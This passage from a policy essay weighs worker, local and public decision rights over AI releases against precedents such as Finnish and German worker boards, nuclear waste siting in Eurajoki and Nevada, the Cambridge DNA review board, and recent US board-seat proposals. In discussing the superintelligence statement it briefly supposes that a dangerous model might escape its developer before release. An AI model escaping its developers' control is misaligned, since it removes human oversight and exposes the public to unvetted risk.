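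Later research found similar results. After Finland introduced worker representation in 1991 for firms with at least 150 employees, wages rose slightly and productivity rose somewhat more. Firms didn't cluster just below 150 employees, as they would have if they had expected the rule to be very costly. Jäger and Schoefer also found no significant effect of ten European reforms on economic growth, although country-level estimates are less precise.

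One explanation they offer is that worker directors have little formal power, because shareholders can outvote them. The research is therefore reassuring about giving workers a few seats on an AI company's board, but it can't show what would happen if workers could veto a release. It also measured wages and investment, and an AI company could do well on both while putting other people at risk.

A more basic problem is that a developer's employees often gain from a release. In the earlier example of 100 people, a full release suited them best. If employees elected directors to protect their interests, those directors would vote against the interests of the exposed non-users.

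Employees can also have great power without board seats. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and the company reinstated him within days. Many of them stood to profit from a planned share sale, so an outsider could hardly have counted on them to restrain the company, though they may also have sincerely thought the board was wrong. Worker directors would be more useful for passing on warnings from safety staff, who often know about a problem first.

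### A veto in Finland and an objection in Nevada

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave local people a much stronger right. A company that wanted to build a nuclear waste repository needed a "decision in principle" from the government, which parliament then had to confirm. The government could approve the project only if the elected council of the host municipality was in favour, and parliament could not override a refusal. Neighbouring municipalities could give an opinion but had no veto.

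The waste company Posiva studied four sites in detail and in 1999 applied to build at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000. Parliament confirmed the decision in 2001 by 159 votes to 3, and Posiva received its construction licence in 2015.

Most places lack the reasons Eurajoki had to agree. Eurajoki already had two nuclear reactors, which brought jobs and tax revenue, and many residents knew people who worked there. Posiva also agreed to rent and restore a manor house owned by the municipality, which helped pay for a new home for the elderly. The veto made this kind of bargain more likely, since Posiva couldn't build without the council's consent. But because the council said yes, the case doesn't show how the country would have coped with a refusal.

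Voters in two Swedish municipalities, Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, rejected further studies for a nuclear waste repository. The waste company looked elsewhere, which it could do because other municipalities were interested.

American law let a state object to a nuclear waste repository but allowed Congress to override the objection. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the governor or legislature could submit a notice of disapproval after the president had recommended a site. The project then stopped unless both houses of Congress voted to approve it within 90 days of session, so Nevada could block a repository only if at least one house withheld approval.

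In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for nuclear waste. President George W. Bush recommended the site in February 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn submitted Nevada's objection in April. The House overrode the objection by 306 to 117 in May, and the decisive Senate vote in July was 60 to 39. Members from the other 49 states had an interest in sending the waste to Nevada.

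Winning those votes didn't get the repository built. Nevada fought the project in court and over water permits, and its senator Harry Reid became majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the work, after the government had spent billions of dollars on a site that its neighbours had never accepted. Reid's influence probably mattered more than the formal objection, so a state with a less powerful senator might well have ended up with the waste.

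A right to refuse is easiest to respect when the project can go somewhere else. Finland was looking for one willing municipality among several, while Congress had removed the alternatives before Nevada could object. The two cases alone therefore don't show that a local veto works and an objection that others can override doesn't.

### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, the same kind of research that scientists had paused before the Asilomar conference. It would have had the second-highest of four containment levels. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings at which scientists disagreed sharply about the danger. In July the city council called for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it.

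The city manager appointed a board of residents to study the matter. None of its members, who included a nurse and a structural engineer, worked with recombinant DNA. They spent months reading and hearing evidence, and had scientists from both sides debate in front of them. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the new federal guidelines, with some additional safeguards. The board could only advise, but in February the council turned its recommendations into a binding local law. Congress had the power to override that law and considered bills that might have done so, but it didn't pass them.

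The dispute delayed the experiments by about seven months. Many scientists later thought the original fears had been exaggerated, so the delay may have prevented no harm. The dispute doesn't seem to have driven research away. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, mostly because Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are there, although clear local rules may have helped.

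The Cambridge board is a partial answer to Himmelreich's worry that public participation is short-sighted. Its members had heard alarming things at the hearings, but with time and access to experts they reached a moderate conclusion that neither the mayor nor Harvard had dictated. But they had an easier task than a panel on a frontier AI system would have, because scientists had already spent two years working on safety guidelines.

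### Rights that need a boundary

In all these cases the law could define who held the right, because a workplace has a staff and a municipality has residents. These groups included most of the people with the greatest stake in the decision, but never everyone affected. People along the roads to Yucca Mountain also had an interest in the waste, and Eurajoki's neighbours could only comment.

A workplace sometimes lacks a clear boundary. In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of people whose work a company organises mainly through an app. According to a presentation from the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (2026), the court ruled that these workers can elect a separate works council for an area only if the area is an establishment or an independent part of one, with some organisation of its own. Without that organisation, people who do the same job in the same city may have no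 local works council to elect.

A general-purpose model has no site. If the developer publishes its weights, people in both Eurajoki and Nevada face the consequences, and no municipality can keep the model out. If every municipality had a veto over the release, any one of them could block it against the wishes of the rest. The boundary problem would also return, because legislators would have to justify giving a veto to towns but not to hospitals or trade unions.

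Because data centres have physical sites, residents have been able to use planning rules against them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to annex land for a large data centre known as Project Blue. The developer pursued the project outside the city limits instead. A council can protect its residents' water and electricity this way, but it has little effect on what a company does with a model it can train elsewhere.

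Local rights are better suited to decisions about where people use a model. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019 and required them to get the elected Board of Supervisors' approval for other surveillance technology. A refusal bound only the city's departments. Voters could override the supervisors, and in 2024 they partly did so by letting the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval.

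The water company from the earlier examples might want to give a hosted version of the flaw-finding system access to its control software. Its engineers know what happens when a pump stops unexpectedly, and its customers would suffer if the system made a mistake. Both groups are small enough to elect representatives. If they refused access, the developer could sell the system to another utility, much as the Swedish waste company looked for another municipality. They could also change their minds after seeing how the system worked elsewhere.

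Such a refusal might be a mistake. If the engineers rejected the system because they disliked being monitored, flaws in the software would remain and customers would bear the risk. A neutral chair who could overrule them, as in a German conciliation committee, would be a sensible safeguard. Even the best decision about the company's own use wouldn't stop criminals from attacking its pumps with a copy obtained elsewhere, so a right over deployment can't replace a check on the release.

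American employees have no general equivalent of works councils, so they depend mostly on unions. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which film and television studios can't require writers to use AI software. In a letter, the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) asks that workers be free to unionise so that they can take part in decisions about the development and deployment of AI. The writers' contract suggests that unions can have considerable influence over deployment. But few of the people at risk from a release work for its developer, so bargaining between the developer and its employees would leave out most of those at risk.

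### Public seats on AI companies' boards

Several American politicians have proposed giving workers or the public power inside AI developers. On 1 October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal published a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which she had not introduced as a bill by late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and a smaller one would need approval from a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years and reserve board seats for a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist.

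Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than this by giving the federal government voting shares in AI companies and equal representation on their boards, so that it could block harmful decisions, according to his plan as quoted in the Miami Herald. The president might nominate the public's directors and the Senate confirm them. The Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed proposed in *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) that a majority of directors at frontier companies be public appointees or democratically elected.

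The number of seats makes a large difference. The table assumes that the board decides each release by a simple majority vote and that the directors in question vote together.

| Arrangement | Worker or public seats | Can block a release | Can approve one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company with 500 to 2,000 employees | One third | No | No |
| Larger German company | Half, but shareholders' side breaks ties | No | No |
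| Jayapal | Three reserved seats | Only if they are at least half the board | Only if they are a majority |
| Sanders | Equal representation | Yes, if a tie means refusal | No |
| El-Sayed | Half plus one | Yes | Yes |

On a board of nine, Jayapal's three directors would lose whenever the other six voted together against them. They would still have some value, because they would see the company's plans and could ask awkward questions. Jäger and colleagues note that German supervisory boards mostly decide unanimously, so worker directors may have more influence than their votes alone would give them.

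The stronger decision right in Jayapal's framework belongs to federal officials. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, and inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. A shutdown would work for a hosted model but not for copies of published weights. The framework also doesn't define an "AI company", so it is not yet clear which businesses would need a charter. Congress would have to vote on each charter renewal for the largest companies, which would let politicians with grievances make demands.

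Sanders's plan would give the public a real veto, but it would also give the government a reason to approve profitable releases, because his fund could pay dividends to Americans and those dividends would probably fall if the companies earned less. El-Sayed's majority would avoid deadlock, though directors appointed by a president might use it to help that president. His campaign cites Norway's influence over the energy company Equinor as a precedent, but the Norwegian state owns about two-thirds of Equinor's shares, so its position is closer to that of an ordinary majority owner.

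### Public buy-in and public input

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

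This would give the public something like a veto, since scientific agreement alone wouldn't lift the ban. It would also apply during development, when a dangerous model might escape from its developer before being released. But the statement doesn't say whose support counts, how to measure it or whether the public could withdraw it later. In a survey of American adults that the institute published at about the same time, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. A survey like this is good evidence that people are worried, but it would be a poor way to exercise a veto, because respondents have only a few minutes to think and whoever writes the question can influence the answer.

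OpenAI and Anthropic both tried more careful ways of consulting the public in 2023. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic methods for choosing the rules that AI systems should follow. The projects covered questions such as how a chatbot should answer contested political questions, and OpenAI said at the outset that it didn't intend the experiments to bind its decisions.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The researchers then trained a small model on a "constitution" based on the most widely supported principles. About half of the public's principles overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. In tests, the new model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's constitution and was about as good at language and mathematics.

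The exercise influenced a model's behaviour, although the model was a research experiment. Anthropic itself later chose one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to add to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Neither company asked the public whether to release a model or gave participants any way to enforce the results. These exercises are evidence that ordinary people can contribute useful rules for a chatbot, but they didn't test a right to decide how models are released.

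A citizens' assembly could deal with the release decision more directly. Organisers choose members by lottery to roughly resemble the population, and the members hear evidence and deliberate over several weekends. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members and a chair. It recommended replacing the constitutional ban on most abortions, and about 66 per cent of voters agreed to repeal the ban in a 2018 referendum. The assembly couldn't change the constitution itself, but the government had committed to responding to its recommendations, and voters made the final decision.

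France's experience was less encouraging. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then rejected some of them and weakened others. Many members felt he had broken his word, and they had no way to hold him to it. An AI company that convened an assembly about its own releases could likewise reject or weaken the assembly's proposals.

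An assembly would be too slow to judge every new model. The Cambridge board took months over one type of research, and a developer may release several models in that time. An assembly would be better suited to questions that don't change with each model, such as how much added risk to the water supply is acceptable in return for quicker software repairs. A law could require the legislature to vote on the assembly's recommendations within, say, six months and explain any it rejected. A regulator would then apply the resulting limits to particular releases.

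The members would need experts whom the developers hadn't chosen, and the assembly should meet again every few years as the technology changes. Organisers could also invite people from other countries. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, discussed climate change before the United Nations conference in Glasgow. Governments had no duty to respond to it, and a worldwide assembly on AI would have the same weakness unless some governments committed in advance to respond.
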